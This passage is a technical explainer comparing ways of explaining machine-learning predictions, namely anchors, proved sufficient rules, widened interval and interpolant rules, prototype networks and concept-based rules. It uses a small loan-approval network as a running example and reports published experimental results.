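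The reply is right that the differences do not prove a sampling error. Ribeiro and colleagues' held-out results also support it, since anchors for their ordinary neural network averaged between 93% and 97% precision on the same three datasets. But Narodytska and colleagues did not report held-out precision for their binarized networks, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from impossible inputs.

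The reply also depends on the software sampling realistic inputs, which it only partly does. It copies the free values from any row, including rows that don't meet the rule's conditions. Consider a town where half of the applicants have income and savings and the other half have neither. Everyone with an income gets the loan, so "steady income, therefore approve" has a precision of 100%. The software would set x1 to 1 and copy the rest from a random row. Half of its samples would have an income but no savings, which never happens in this town, and it would estimate a precision of 50%.

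The estimate can also be too high. If half of the town has only an income and the other half has only savings, the network refuses everybody. When the software explains the approval of a newcomer who has both, it again estimates 50% for the same rule, but the rule is wrong about every resident it covers.

A better solution is to model the population explicitly. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) defines a rule's probability under a distribution over the features, so that the guarantee applies to realistic inputs. If that distribution doesn't match the population, the guarantee may not hold.

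A reported precision therefore means little unless the distribution is also stated. A bank that wants to know how a rule works for customers like its past ones should test it on real applicants. If the bank is worried about unusual or falsified applications, the low counts on the Adult data are a reason to distrust anchors, and a proof over all combinations is the appropriate standard. In either case, an applicant cannot tell from a precision of 95% whether they are among the 5% of exceptions, who may all belong to one group of people.

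### Anchors and sufficient rules for tree ensembles

*Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods by Answer Set Programming* (Takemura and Inoue, 2024) compares both kinds of method on the same tree models, which helps show how much coverage exceptions gain. Takemura and Inoue took sufficient rules from the PyXAI library and measured precision and coverage on held-out samples from 14 datasets. Anchors ran out of memory on one dataset. These are some of the results for random forests, with averages over the other 13 datasets.

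| Dataset | Conditions, anchors | Conditions, sufficient | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, sufficient | Seconds, anchors | Seconds, sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 3.1 | 18.8 | 36% | 3% | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Taiwanese credit | 1.6 | 42.6 | 61% | 4% | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Cars | 2.2 | 4.9 | 21% | 19% | 5.9 | 0.4 |
| Ionosphere | 2.9 | 126.4 | 3% | 4% | 35.4 | 0.2 |
| Average of 13 | 2.7 | 35.2 | 21% | 7% | 17.7 | 1.0 |

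Anchors had a precision of at least 98% on every dataset, so allowing a small share of exceptions roughly tripled the average coverage. They covered more than the sufficient rules on 11 of the 13 datasets. The difference in length is exaggerated, because Takemura and Inoue turned off the feature of PyXAI that merges overlapping thresholds. The sufficient rules had a precision of 99% instead of 100% on three datasets. The paper doesn't discuss this, but a proved rule can't have exceptions, so the forest the solver analysed may have differed slightly from the one that made the predictions.

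Allowing exceptions gains little when a short exact rule exists. Anchors lost their advantage for single decision trees, where sufficient rules covered more than anchors on nine of the 13 datasets and the same on two, with perfect precision. One likely reason is that the anchors software first divides each numerical feature into fixed intervals, while the sufficient rules use the tree's own thresholds.

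Anchors also did badly on LightGBM, a method that builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. On 12 of the 13 datasets, the average anchor had between 15 and 142 conditions and covered at most 5% of samples. Takemura and Inoue suggest that the precision requirement forced the search to produce such specific anchors. PyXAI did not support LightGBM, so there were no sufficient rules to compare with the anchors.

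Allowing exceptions probably increases coverage for neural networks too, and perhaps by more than for forests. Sufficient rules for forests can use thresholds, while the usual proved rule for a network fixes real-valued features at exact values and so covers almost nobody. It is less certain that anchors for networks would also be short. The LightGBM results show that anchor length depends on the model, and in the tests by Ribeiro and colleagues, anchors covered less for the neural network than for the trees on all three datasets.

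The solver was faster than anchors on every random forest tested, but this result does not carry over to neural networks, where the solver's running time can grow steeply with each added layer. Anchors needs only the model's outputs, so it can explain networks, such as Llama 3 8B, that are far too large for any current verifier.

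## How can a rule be widened to cover more samples?

When features are real-valued, a proved rule that fixes exact values, such as "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, therefore approve", covers hardly any samples besides the one it explains. *Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples*, an anonymous conference submission, gives the example of a patient with a blood pressure of 140.0. The rule that explains this patient's diagnosis doesn't apply to someone with a blood pressure of 140.1, even though the difference could be a measurement error.

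A program can widen such a rule and still prove that it holds. It can stretch the fixed values into intervals, one feature at a time, or set the width of the intervals in advance and look for a rule that holds across them. It can also allow conditions that combine several features, such as a minimum for the sum of income and savings. The table shows the result of each approach for the applicant (1, 1, 1, 0), who has income, savings and a guarantor but no property.

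| Type of rule | Conditions for "approve" | Area | Covers (0.8, 0.8)? | Covers (0.6, 1)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | 0 | no | no |
| Inflated | x1 ≥ 0.5, x2 = 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| δ-robust | x1 ≥ 0.75, x2 ≥ 0.75 | 0.0625 | yes | no |
| Space explanation | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 | 0.125 | yes | yes |

A rule's area is the share of all combinations of income and savings that meet its conditions. Since all four rules allow any value for guarantor and property, the area is also the rule's volume, which is its share of the whole input space.

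### Stretching one feature at a time

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, start from an abductive explanation and replace each fixed value with a set of values that includes it. The result is an inflated explanation if no set can grow any further without making the rule insufficient. For a numerical feature, the program works as follows:

1. Ask the solver whether the feature can go all the way to the top of its range without changing the class.
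2. If it can't, raise the upper limit in small steps until the solver finds a counterexample, then go back one step.
3. Do the same for the lower limit.
4. Keep the resulting interval and move on to the next feature.

In one example, a student's final score is the higher of the research project mark and a weighted average of the other marks. A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. The abductive explanation for one student's B is "quiz = 5 and project = 8". Using steps of 0.2, the program widens this to "quiz between 0 and 6.6, and project between 7 and 8.8". The student learns much more from the wider rule, for example that a lower quiz mark would not have changed the grade.

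If a feature has categories instead of numbers, the program tries adding each of the other categories to the rule. A rule that predicts a high accident risk for a young adult with a red car becomes "young adult or senior, with a red, blue, green or black car".

The order of the features matters, as it does for deletion. For the loan applicant, the program can lower income to 0.5 as long as savings stay at 1. It then can't lower savings, because an applicant with an income of 0.5 needs savings of 1. If it starts with savings, it returns "x1 = 1 and x2 ≥ 0.5" instead. Both rules have an area of 0, although neither interval in either rule can be widened further.

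In their survey, Kolárik and colleagues note that features widened earlier generally get wider intervals than later ones, so the volume is usually not the largest possible. They suggest limiting the number of steps. This no longer guarantees that the intervals are as wide as they can be, but it may produce a larger volume. With steps of 0.05 and at most five steps per feature, the loan rule becomes "x1 ≥ 0.75 and x2 ≥ 0.75", which is the largest rectangle possible. Searching directly for the largest inflated rule takes much more computation, according to a 2025 result cited in *Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples*.

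The stretched intervals also make contrastive explanations more specific. Izza and colleagues prove that a program can build these explanations from the values outside the intervals. For (1, 1, 1, 0), the explanation "income" becomes "income below 0.5".

The method for inflating explanations was tested on random forests of 100 trees trained on 38 datasets. A forest compares each feature with a limited number of thresholds, so the program can treat the ranges between thresholds as categories. An inflated explanation took about 7 seconds on average. On the slowest dataset it took 144 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for an abductive explanation.

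On three artificial datasets with yes-or-no features, the program could not widen any condition. This follows from the definition of an abductive explanation, which has no unnecessary conditions. Widening a yes-or-no condition would allow both values and so remove the condition. On the other datasets, Izza and colleagues counted how many values or ranges the program added. These counts show that the rules became wider, but not how many more samples they covered.

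### Choosing the width in advance

A δ-robust explanation allows each feature it mentions to vary slightly, by up to the same distance δ, and the other features to take any value. (This δ is not the precision threshold from the previous section.) A neighbourhood rule instead fixes the features it mentions and lets the others vary slightly.

*Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples* slightly modifies the deletion algorithm. The new version first checks whether the class stays the same when every feature is within δ of the instance's value. If not, there is no rule for this δ. Otherwise it frees one feature at a time, as usual, while the features still in the rule can vary by up to δ.

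For (1, 1, 1, 0) and δ = 0.25, the first check succeeds because income and savings of at least 0.75 make h1 at least 0.5. The program then frees the guarantor and property and keeps income and savings. At δ = 0.26, h1 can fall to 0.48, and no rule exists.

More slack can also make a rule longer and its volume smaller. For the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1), the program returns a rule with two conditions and a volume of 0.0625 at δ = 0.25. At δ = 0.3, neither pair of features is enough, but all four are, because each hidden unit is then at least 0.4. The new rule has four conditions and a volume of 0.3⁴, or about 0.008. Two of these four features are unnecessary when the values are exact, which contradicts the paper's remark that the features in a δ-robust explanation always form an ordinary abductive explanation.

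The experiments compared δ-robust rules with inflated rules that used the same features, on small networks with two hidden layers of 10 units, trained on five tabular datasets. The δ-robust rules took between a thirtieth and a quarter of the time to compute, because inflating a rule can take hundreds of solver calls. Depending on the dataset, they covered "up to 20–50%" of the inflated rules' area.

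This percentage is hard to interpret. In one example, the inflated rule had to fix one feature at a single value, so its volume was 0, yet the paper reports that the δ-robust rule covered 43% of the inflated rule's area. The measure therefore can't be volume in the usual sense, and may be the total width of the intervals. On the loan network, the result depends on which measure is used, because the inflated and δ-robust rules both have a total width of 0.5 but only the δ-robust rule has any volume.

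The slack δ was also small. With every feature scaled from 0 to 1, fewer than half of the samples in a leaf dataset had a rule once δ reached 0.03. In a glass dataset, the share fell below half at 0.04, and in a wine dataset, more than half still had a rule at 0.09.

### One rule for a group

The same paper extends the method to groups, such as five patients with similar records and the same diagnosis:

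1. Calculate the mean of the group's feature values, and check that the network gives this average sample the same class as the group.
2. Set the slack for each feature to δ times its standard deviation in the group, so that features that differ more among the members get wider intervals.
3. Find a δ-robust explanation for the average sample.

The resulting rule is proved, but it may not cover the group. Suppose one applicant has 1 for income and 0.6 for savings, another has 0.6 and 1, and neither has a guarantor or property. The network approves both applicants and their average, which has 0.8 for both income and savings. The standard deviation is 0.2 for both features, so δ = 0.25 gives the rule "income and savings both between 0.75 and 0.85, therefore approve", which covers neither applicant.

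A larger δ does not help, because any pair of intervals that includes both applicants also includes someone with 0.6 for income and 0.6 for savings, whom the network refuses. The condition x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 covers both applicants and excludes this person.

The paper reports that its group rules were not valid for every member, because the members differed by more than a proof could allow. It therefore evaluated which features the rules used. It scored each feature by the share of abductive explanations that contain it, giving extra weight to short explanations, and compared the scores from the group rules with those of each member. Over six kinds of data, the average rank correlation was between about 0.64 and 0.91, compared with 0.36 to 0.63 for SHAP. Explaining every member separately and averaging the scores gave 0.56 to 0.91 but took about ten times as long.

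SHAP was at a disadvantage here because the members' scores were based on abductive explanations. The slack contributed little, since the correlations with δ = 0 were almost as high, and higher on the leaf data. Setting δ = 0 amounts to explaining the average sample with exact values.

### Conditions that combine features

Intervals can't express that more savings make up for less income. Labbaf and colleagues therefore allow any formula over the inputs that guarantees the class, and call it a space explanation. In the loan network, x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 covers twice the area of the largest rectangle, and this ratio grows quickly with the number of features. If a network tolerated a total shortfall of 0.5 across ten features instead of two, a condition on their sum would cover about 2,800 times the volume of the largest set of intervals.

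To find such formulas, they use Craig interpolation, a technique from logic that William Craig published in 1957. It starts with two statements, A and B, that can't both be true. An interpolant is a third statement I with three properties:

- A implies I.
- I and B can't both be true.
- I mentions only variables that occur in both A and B.

Here A gives the instance's feature values, and B combines the network's equations with the condition that the output is not the class predicted for the instance. A and B contradict each other because the network assigns that class to the instance. They share only the input features as variables, so the interpolant I is a condition on the inputs. The instance satisfies I because A implies it, and any input that satisfies I gets the same class because I contradicts B.

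The solver extracts the interpolant from its proof of the contradiction. For the applicant (1, 1, 1, 0), the proof could go like this:

1. The instance has x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, so x1 + x2 ≥ 2.
2. If the network refuses, h1 + h2 < 0.5. Since h1 is at least x1 + x2 − 1 and h2 is at least 0, this means x1 + x2 < 1.5.
3. These two inequalities contradict each other.

Both steps constrain the sum x1 + x2, and any limit between 1.5 and 2 separates their results. Using the result of step 1 as the interpolant gives the rule x1 + x2 ≥ 2, which only the exact values meet. Negating the result of step 2 gives x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5, the widest of these rules. The halfway limit gives x1 + x2 ≥ 1.75.

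By Farkas' lemma, whenever a set of linear inequalities is contradictory, some weighted sum of them makes the contradiction obvious, so the solver can always find such a step. A larger network isn't linear, so the proof has to consider cases in which each unit is on or off. The solver then joins the formulas from these cases with "and" and "or", which makes the combined formula long.

Labbaf and colleagues compared three types of rule on a network with 50 hidden units that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 features. They counted a feature as relaxed if the rule did not fix it at a single value, and each equation or inequality as one term.

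| Type of rule | Features relaxed | Terms | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Intervals | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Interpolants | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

Interpolation needs only one solver call, however many features there are, because a single proof provides the whole rule. It was also the fastest method on this network.

The percentages exaggerate the difference in generality. A feature counts as relaxed even if it can vary by only a tiny amount, and Labbaf and colleagues strictly limited how many times the interval program could attempt to widen each interval. When they checked whether one rule contained the other, they consistently found that each covered some inputs the other missed.

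Interpolation can also start from a rule instead of the instance, in which case it always returns a rule at least as general as the starting one. Starting from the interval rules, it produced strictly more general rules with 63.5 terms on average.

### Using the state of each hidden unit

The proof takes much longer for networks with more layers. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) report in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* that the original interpolation method never finished in tests on networks with more than four hidden layers. They reduce the number of cases by using whether each hidden unit is on or off for the instance.

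One option is to fix the units in these states. For an applicant with only income and savings, (1, 1, 0, 0), the first hidden unit is on and the second is off. With both fixed, the network reduces to h1 = x1 + x2 − 1 and h2 = 0, so there are no cases left to consider, and interpolation gives x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5. The program must then add the conditions under which the units stay in these states, x1 + x2 > 1 and x3 + x4 ≤ 1. The first is redundant, so the final rule is:

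x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 and x3 + x4 ≤ 1, therefore approve.

This rule is proved for the original network, because the original and the simplified network agree wherever the added conditions hold. But it covers only half the volume that x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 covers alone, and it excludes the applicant who has everything. If a unit is very close to switching, fixing its state could leave the rule almost no room around the instance, so the program can leave such units unfixed.

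Guiding is a milder option. The solver goes layer by layer and first tries the state each unit has for the instance, but it can still try the other state. This changes only the order of the search, so the rule needs no extra conditions.

A hybrid method fixes some units and guides the rest. It searches for a similar input that gets a different class and compares the units' states for the two inputs. Units whose states differ probably matter for the decision, so the program leaves them free to switch and fixes the others.

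Kolárik and colleagues tested these options on 100 samples from each of five datasets, with a limit of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. Their image networks had up to 14 hidden layers of 50 units each (700 units in total), and their networks for medical data had up to eight layers. Labbaf and colleagues had tested networks with at most four hidden layers and 200 hidden units.

All three options were much faster than the original method. Fixing every unit worked best on traffic signs and medical data, but it sometimes ran out of time on deep networks for digits and small photos, where the hybrid method did better. VeriX was slower on images, where it needs a separate check for each pixel, and slightly faster on the heart-attack data. With 200 units per layer, only some of the methods could explain networks of every depth.

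On heart-attack networks with one to four layers, fixing units widened the rules, although it might be expected to narrow them, as it did for the loan applicant. Every rule found by guiding was contained in the corresponding rule found by fixing all the units. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that interpolation can generalize more easily when there are no cases to combine. But they used a setting that keeps rules close to the instance, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. With settings that produce wider rules, often neither rule contained the other, so the comparison was inconclusive.

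### Reading a wider rule

An interval rule is nearly as easy to read as one with exact values, since each condition still concerns one feature. Rules whose conditions combine several features quickly become unreadable. On a network for handwritten digits with 200 hidden units, Labbaf and colleagues report formulas with 209 terms on average, and the setting intended to give the widest rules produced over 67,000 terms. These rules are even larger for deep networks, where Kolárik and colleagues report that each takes up to tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for a VeriX rule.

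Removing a term from a rule can only widen it, and removing unnecessary terms helps on small networks. For one setting on the heart-attack data, it shortened the average rule from 51 terms to 3.8, but increased the time from 0.04 seconds to about 17. On the obesity and digit networks, removing every unnecessary term took too long.

Another way to get a readable rule is to widen only two or three features and fix the others at the instance's values. Labbaf and colleagues used this to plot how pairs of features interact. In one plot, the predicted risk of a heart attack is high for older patients with lower blood pressure. They give this as an example of a relation that resembles a real-world phenomenon, although doctors usually associate heart attacks with high blood pressure. The formula proves what the network does, but the network's behavior may reflect a quirk of the data.

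A plot that hides some of a complicated rule's features can mislead in two ways. The survey by Kolárik and colleagues distinguishes slices from projections. A slice fixes the hidden features, so it shows only part of the rule. A projection includes a point if at least one combination of values for the hidden features would satisfy the rule. For x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5, a projection onto income and the guarantor includes every income from 0.5 upwards. An income of 0.5 is enough only for someone with 1 for savings, but a reader could easily conclude from the plot that it is always enough.

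For images, a program can look for the darkest version of the picture that the rule still covers. The rule allows the pixels that turned black to change. Kolárik and colleagues produced such pictures in a few seconds and argue that the formulas' size therefore does not prevent people from interpreting them. But each picture shows only one input that the rule covers, and a person can't tell from it which other images the rule covers.

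They also tried to control the shape of the rules from the start by having a program fill in the numbers in simple templates, such as an upper or lower limit on a unit's output. This worked on some of the medical networks, especially when the units were fixed, but the program timed out on all the images.

### Does a larger volume mean more samples?

Volume equals coverage only if samples are spread evenly over the input space. On the 16 inputs made of 0s and 1s, all four rules in the first table cover the same four applicants, although their areas range from 0 to 0.125. A rule with zero volume can cover more people than one with positive volume. Suppose everyone in a town has savings (x2) of 1, and incomes (x1) are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The inflated rule, "x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 = 1", covers half of the town, while the δ-robust rule, "x1 ≥ 0.75 and x2 ≥ 0.75", covers a quarter.

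Volume also becomes hard to use when there are many features. A rule with ten conditions, each allowing half of a feature's range, has a volume of less than 0.001, but it could still cover a large share of real samples if they cluster around the instance. If a rule fixes even one feature, its volume is 0, so the survey by Kolárik and colleagues suggests comparing rules first by the number of fixed features and then by the volume within the remaining ones. The volume of an irregular shape is difficult to calculate, and a program may have to estimate it by sampling.

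Containment is a more reliable guide to which rule covers more samples. If every input that meets one rule also meets another, the second rule contains the first and covers at least as many samples in any population. The condition x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 contains the other three loan rules, so it covers at least as many applicants as each of them in every town. The inflated and δ-robust rules don't contain each other, and which one covers more applicants depends on the town. Containment doesn't show how large the gain in coverage is, and the gain can be zero, as it is for the 0/1 inputs.

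Measuring the gain requires counting samples. Labbaf and colleagues say that their rules often cover many samples at once, but their comparisons use relaxed features and containment. Takemura and Inoue did count held-out samples, though for random forests. Proved rules for forests consist of thresholds, so they already allow ranges of values. One type of rule lists all the thresholds on the instance's paths through the trees, and another removes the unnecessary ones. Some of the results were:

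| Dataset | Conditions, all thresholds | Conditions, reduced | Coverage, all thresholds | Coverage, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 21.0 | 4.9 | 1% | 19% |
| Census | 241.6 | 10.8 | 1% | 12% |
| Autism | 62.4 | 11.2 | 2% | 11% |
| Australian credit | 139.1 | 38.3 | 2% | 9% |
| COMPAS | 146.6 | 33.2 | 1% | 2% |

Removing unnecessary thresholds always widens a rule, but the gain in coverage varied greatly between datasets. Coverage rose from 1% to 19% on the cars data but only from 1% to 2% on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, even though the reduced rules had less than a quarter of the original conditions.

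A program can require a rule to cover enough samples, instead of widening the rule and hoping that it covers more. In *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues have the person who wants the explanation supply a set of reference samples, then search for a proved rule that covers enough of them. A bank could use its past customers as the reference samples, so that an applicant gets a rule that has also applied to other people.

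The extra requirement makes the search harder, moving it to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Ordinary deletion can stop at any irreducible rule, but some of these may cover too few reference samples. For the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1), "income and savings" and "a guarantor and property" are both irreducible. If most of the bank's past customers had a guarantor and property but no savings, only the second rule would cover enough of them, so a program that found the first rule would have to keep searching.

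## What should the conditions refer to in images and text?

A condition on a pixel can refer to different things in different photos, unlike a condition such as "savings of at least 0.5", which refers to the same thing for every loan applicant. Suppose a network recognizes a yellow-headed blackbird, and a solver proves a rule that fixes 500 pixels of the photo at their exact values. Twenty of those pixels lie on the bird's yellow forehead. If the bird had turned its head, they would show an eye or the reeds behind it. The rule would then not apply, even if the network still recognized the bird. Allowing a range of brightness for each pixel hardly helps, because objects also appear in different places in other photos.

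Conditions that refer to word positions have the same problem in text. The condition "the fourth word is 'awesome'" is true of "The food was awesome" but not of "Honestly, the food was awesome".

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) argues that conditions meant for a person should refer to something more general than pixels. The candidates differ in what a program can prove and in who can tell whether a new sample meets a condition.

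| Conditions refer to | Example | Proved | Estimated | Who checks a new sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pixels | "this pixel is yellow" | sufficiency | nothing | a program comparing values |
| regions | "this patch of wing is present" | usually nothing | precision on altered images | a program comparing values |
| prototypes | "similar to this beak" | sufficiency | nothing | the network's own early layers |
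| hidden units | "unit 1 is on" | sufficiency, with a solver | nothing | the network |
| named concepts | "yellow forehead" | usually nothing | accuracy and fidelity on test data | a concept detector, or a person |
| word counts | "'awesome' at least twice" | nothing about other samples | confidence from training data | anyone who can count |

### Regions of an image

For images, the anchors method groups neighbouring pixels into regions, and each condition requires a particular region to be present. This makes the rule easier to look at, since a person sees, for example, a wing and a beak instead of scattered dots. To estimate precision, the original program keeps the regions in the rule and pastes other photos over the rest of the image.

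David, Keane and Noh (2019), in *GANchors*, object that the classifier never saw such collages in training, so its answers to them may come from odd combinations of parts. They fill in the rest of the image with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns random numbers into realistic images:

1. Pick some random numbers and generate an image from them.
2. Adjust the numbers until the image roughly matches the original inside the regions that the rule fixes.
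3. Paste the original regions on top and run the classifier.
4. Start again with other random numbers to get another sample.

On handwritten digits, the average explanation took about five seconds with pasted photos and 35 minutes with samples generated by a GAN. Faster versions reduced the 35 minutes to 1.6. The generated samples look more like real digits, so the estimated precision is more relevant to real images. But the estimate also depends on the GAN, and doesn't account for any kind of image that the GAN never produces.

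A better estimate doesn't make the rule transfer to other images, because the condition still refers to the exact pixels of one wing in one place. Rules proved over regions of pixels don't transfer either, for the same reason. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond L₂* that grouping pixels into regions before proving a rule makes the rule larger but easier to interpret.

### Prototypes

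A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. ProtoPNet, the original design of this kind, works in three steps:

1. An encoder, made of ordinary network layers, describes each part of the image with a list of numbers, or latent vector.
2. The network compares these vectors with its prototypes, which are latent vectors from training images. A prototype's activation is its greatest similarity to any part of the new image.
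3. The score of each class is a weighted sum of the activations.

ProtoPNet explains a prediction by showing the prototypes with the highest activations, so the user reads something like "this is a royal penguin because its beak looks like that beak". Soria and colleagues use a small example to show how this can mislead. The prototypes' names only help the reader, since training doesn't produce any.

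| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, image A | Activation, image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Image A scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. If the explanation shows only one prototype, that prototype is the royal beak, with an activation of 8. The same explanation fits image B, but image B scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as an emperor penguin.

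An abductive latent explanation avoids this. It is a condition on the latent representation such that every image that meets it gets the same class. To find one, a program lists prototypes one at a time, starting with the highest activation, and computes the worst case after each addition. For image A, the royal beak alone is not enough. After the program adds the emperor neck patch, which has an activation of 3, no unlisted prototype can exceed 3. In the worst case, the emperor beak and the belly are both at 3 and the royal crest is at 0. Emperor then scores 81 and royal scores 95, so the royal beak and the emperor neck patch are sufficient.

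The proof needs no solver, because it only involves the weighted sums in the last layer. However complicated the encoder is, any image whose activations meet the conditions must get that class. But we have to run the encoder to find out whether an image meets them. Soria, Chihani and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier workshop paper, *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, that the explanations assume the encoder represents the image properly. If the encoder detects a "royal beak" in a photo of an orange traffic cone, the rule is still true of the network, but a person who trusts the name will misapply it.

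The conditions also fix the activations exactly, so a second royal penguin with a beak activation of 8.1 does not meet the rule for image A. In this case we can widen the rule to "royal beak at least 8, all other prototypes at most 3", because a higher beak activation only adds evidence for the royal class.

### How many prototypes are enough?

ProtoPNet explains a prediction with a fixed number of prototypes, which Soria and colleagues set at ten for comparison. They trained one network on each of seven image datasets and found that a sufficient explanation needed more than ten prototypes on average for every dataset except handwritten digits. The average was 25 for cars, 239 for CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, and 897 for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photos. They conclude that nearly all of these networks' original explanations are misleading.

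The averages do not quite support this. For correctly classified cars the average was 12.3, so ten prototypes may have been enough for many of them. The program also treats any combination of activations within its bounds as possible, even if no image could produce it. So when it can't prove that ten prototypes are sufficient, there may be no image that shows they are insufficient. Still, the results show that nobody should assume the ten displayed prototypes determine the class.

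Wrong predictions needed longer explanations than correct ones. The explanations averaged 352 prototypes for misclassified birds and 217 for correctly classified birds. Soria and colleagues suggest that an unusually long explanation could be a sign of an uncertain prediction.

Explanations can also use the distances between prototypes. If part of an image is at distance 2 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the part must be at a distance between 3 and 7 from the second. These explanations list pairs of an image part and a prototype. On CIFAR-10, they needed 8.7 pairs on average, compared with 41.4 prototypes for the simpler method. For misclassified bird images, they had to include all 98,000 possible pairs.

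The 2026 paper extends the proofs to networks that measure similarity in other ways. These are its results for the simpler method on the bird photos.

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in a sufficient explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |

PIP-Net's weights are never negative and are mostly zero, so few prototypes affect any one class. Soria and colleagues recommend this design for networks that need formal explanations. TesNet had the best accuracy and needed far fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet, so shorter explanations did not require a less accurate network here. But even 18 prototypes with exact activations are a lot to read, and some of PIP-Net's explanations were much longer than the average.

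### Patterns of hidden units

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath et al., 2019) proposes conditions on whether hidden units are on or off. In the loan network, the rule "if both hidden units are off, refuse" is proved, because h1 + h2 is then 0. It covers a quarter of the input space. The rule "if the first unit is on, approve" is sufficient for 0/1 inputs but not for fractional ones, because the applicant with 0.7 for income and 0.7 for savings turns the unit on and is refused.

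Such rules can transfer well, since two photos with no matching pixels may still turn on the same units. However, the rules are hard to read. We know what the loan network's units mean because we designed them, but a unit in a trained image network has no name, and a person can only tell whether it is on by running the network.

*Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) uses unit states to choose which inputs appear in the rule, but the states themselves don't appear in it. Fixing every unit in its state for a sample leaves a linear function, whose weights show which inputs matter most for that sample. The program writes the rule in terms of those inputs, so the rule is readable only if the inputs have names.

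### Selecting concepts for a rule

According to the survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a concept bottleneck model has a layer in which each unit stands for one named concept, and the rest of the model predicts the class from these units. Training it requires concept labels as well as class labels. In one model for bird photos, one network estimates 108 attributes, such as "yellow forehead", as numbers between 0 and 1, and a second network predicts the species from those numbers.

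A rule with 108 conditions would be unreadable, so the second network has to learn to rely on few concepts. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, do this separately for each class:

1. For each concept j, add up the absolute values of the weights that lead from it into the network. Call the total γj.
2. Give the concept a score of exp((γj − γmax)/τ), where γmax is the largest total and τ is a constant. The most important concept scores 1.
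3. Multiply each concept's value by its score before the network uses it.
4. During training, penalize the network for spreading importance over many concepts. The penalty is the entropy of the scores, rescaled to add up to 1.
5. After training, keep only concepts with scores of at least 0.5 for the rule.

If τ is 1 and three concepts have totals of 3, 2.8 and 1, their scores are 1, 0.82 and 0.14. The rule can use the first two concepts.

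*Logic Explained Networks* describes three other designs. The ψ network limits every unit to a few inputs so that a program can turn each unit into a small formula. The μ network removes unimportant concepts only at the input. The ReLU network selects concepts for each sample from the linear function it applies to that sample, and removes nothing.

### From one sample to a class rule

To build the rule for one sample, a program counts each selected concept as true if its value is at least 0.5 and false otherwise. It then joins the concepts with "and", putting "not" before the false ones. For example, the rule for a bird with a yellow forehead and mainly black plumage is "yellow forehead and black primary colour, therefore yellow-headed blackbird".

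The program does the same for every sample that the network assigns to the class, and joins the different rules with "or". In the entropy method, it starts with the rules that apply to the most samples and stops adding rules when accuracy on a separate validation set no longer improves. This leaves out rules that fit only a few unusual samples. The program can also simplify the combined rule with a method based on Quine's work on logical formulas. For example, "(person and nose) or (not person and nose)" becomes "nose".

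According to the class rule, the network predicts a yellow-headed blackbird if and only if the conditions hold.

Both papers test the class rules on held-out samples, measuring accuracy against the true labels and fidelity to the network. The table gives the results on the bird data, with a decision tree for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy of model | Accuracy of rules | Fidelity | Terms per class rule |
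|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based | 93.0% | 95.2% | 99.9% | 3.7 |
| μ network | 92.2% | 93.7% | 95.2% | 14.7 |
| ReLU network | 92.3% | 88.0% | 89.3% | 60.6 |
| ψ network | 91.9% | 76.1% | 77.3% | 16.0 |
| Decision tree | 81.6% | 89.4% | 100% | 45.9 |

The rules score higher than some of the models they explain, but the two accuracy columns use different measures and can't be compared directly. The decision tree, for example, has a different figure in each column even though it is identical to its rules. Barbiero and colleagues score the rules by F1, which combines label accuracy with the share of the class that the rule covers. With 200 species, a plain percentage would be misleadingly high, because a rule that never applied to any photo would be right about 99.5% of the time.

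The entropy-based rules for birds are short and agree almost perfectly with the network. On intensive care records, where the task is to predict which patients recover, the rules agreed with the network in only 79% of cases, so a doctor who relied on them would often be wrong about what the network predicts.

### Why these rules carry no proof

The program builds a class rule from the combinations of concepts that occur in the data, but many possible combinations never occur. Ciravegna and colleagues state that they assume the rules hold for unseen combinations. One of their μ networks sorts handwritten digits into odd and even, and its rule for "even" is "not 1, not 3, not 5, not 7 and not 9". A blank page, on which the detector finds no digit, meets all five conditions. According to the rule, the network will classify it as even, but no training image had this combination of concepts.

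Rounding each concept to true or false also causes exceptions. The network uses the exact values, so 0.51 and 0.99 can lead to different classes even though both round to true. If we round the loan network's inputs, "income and savings, therefore approve" is no longer sufficient, because the refused applicant with 0.7 for each meets both conditions.

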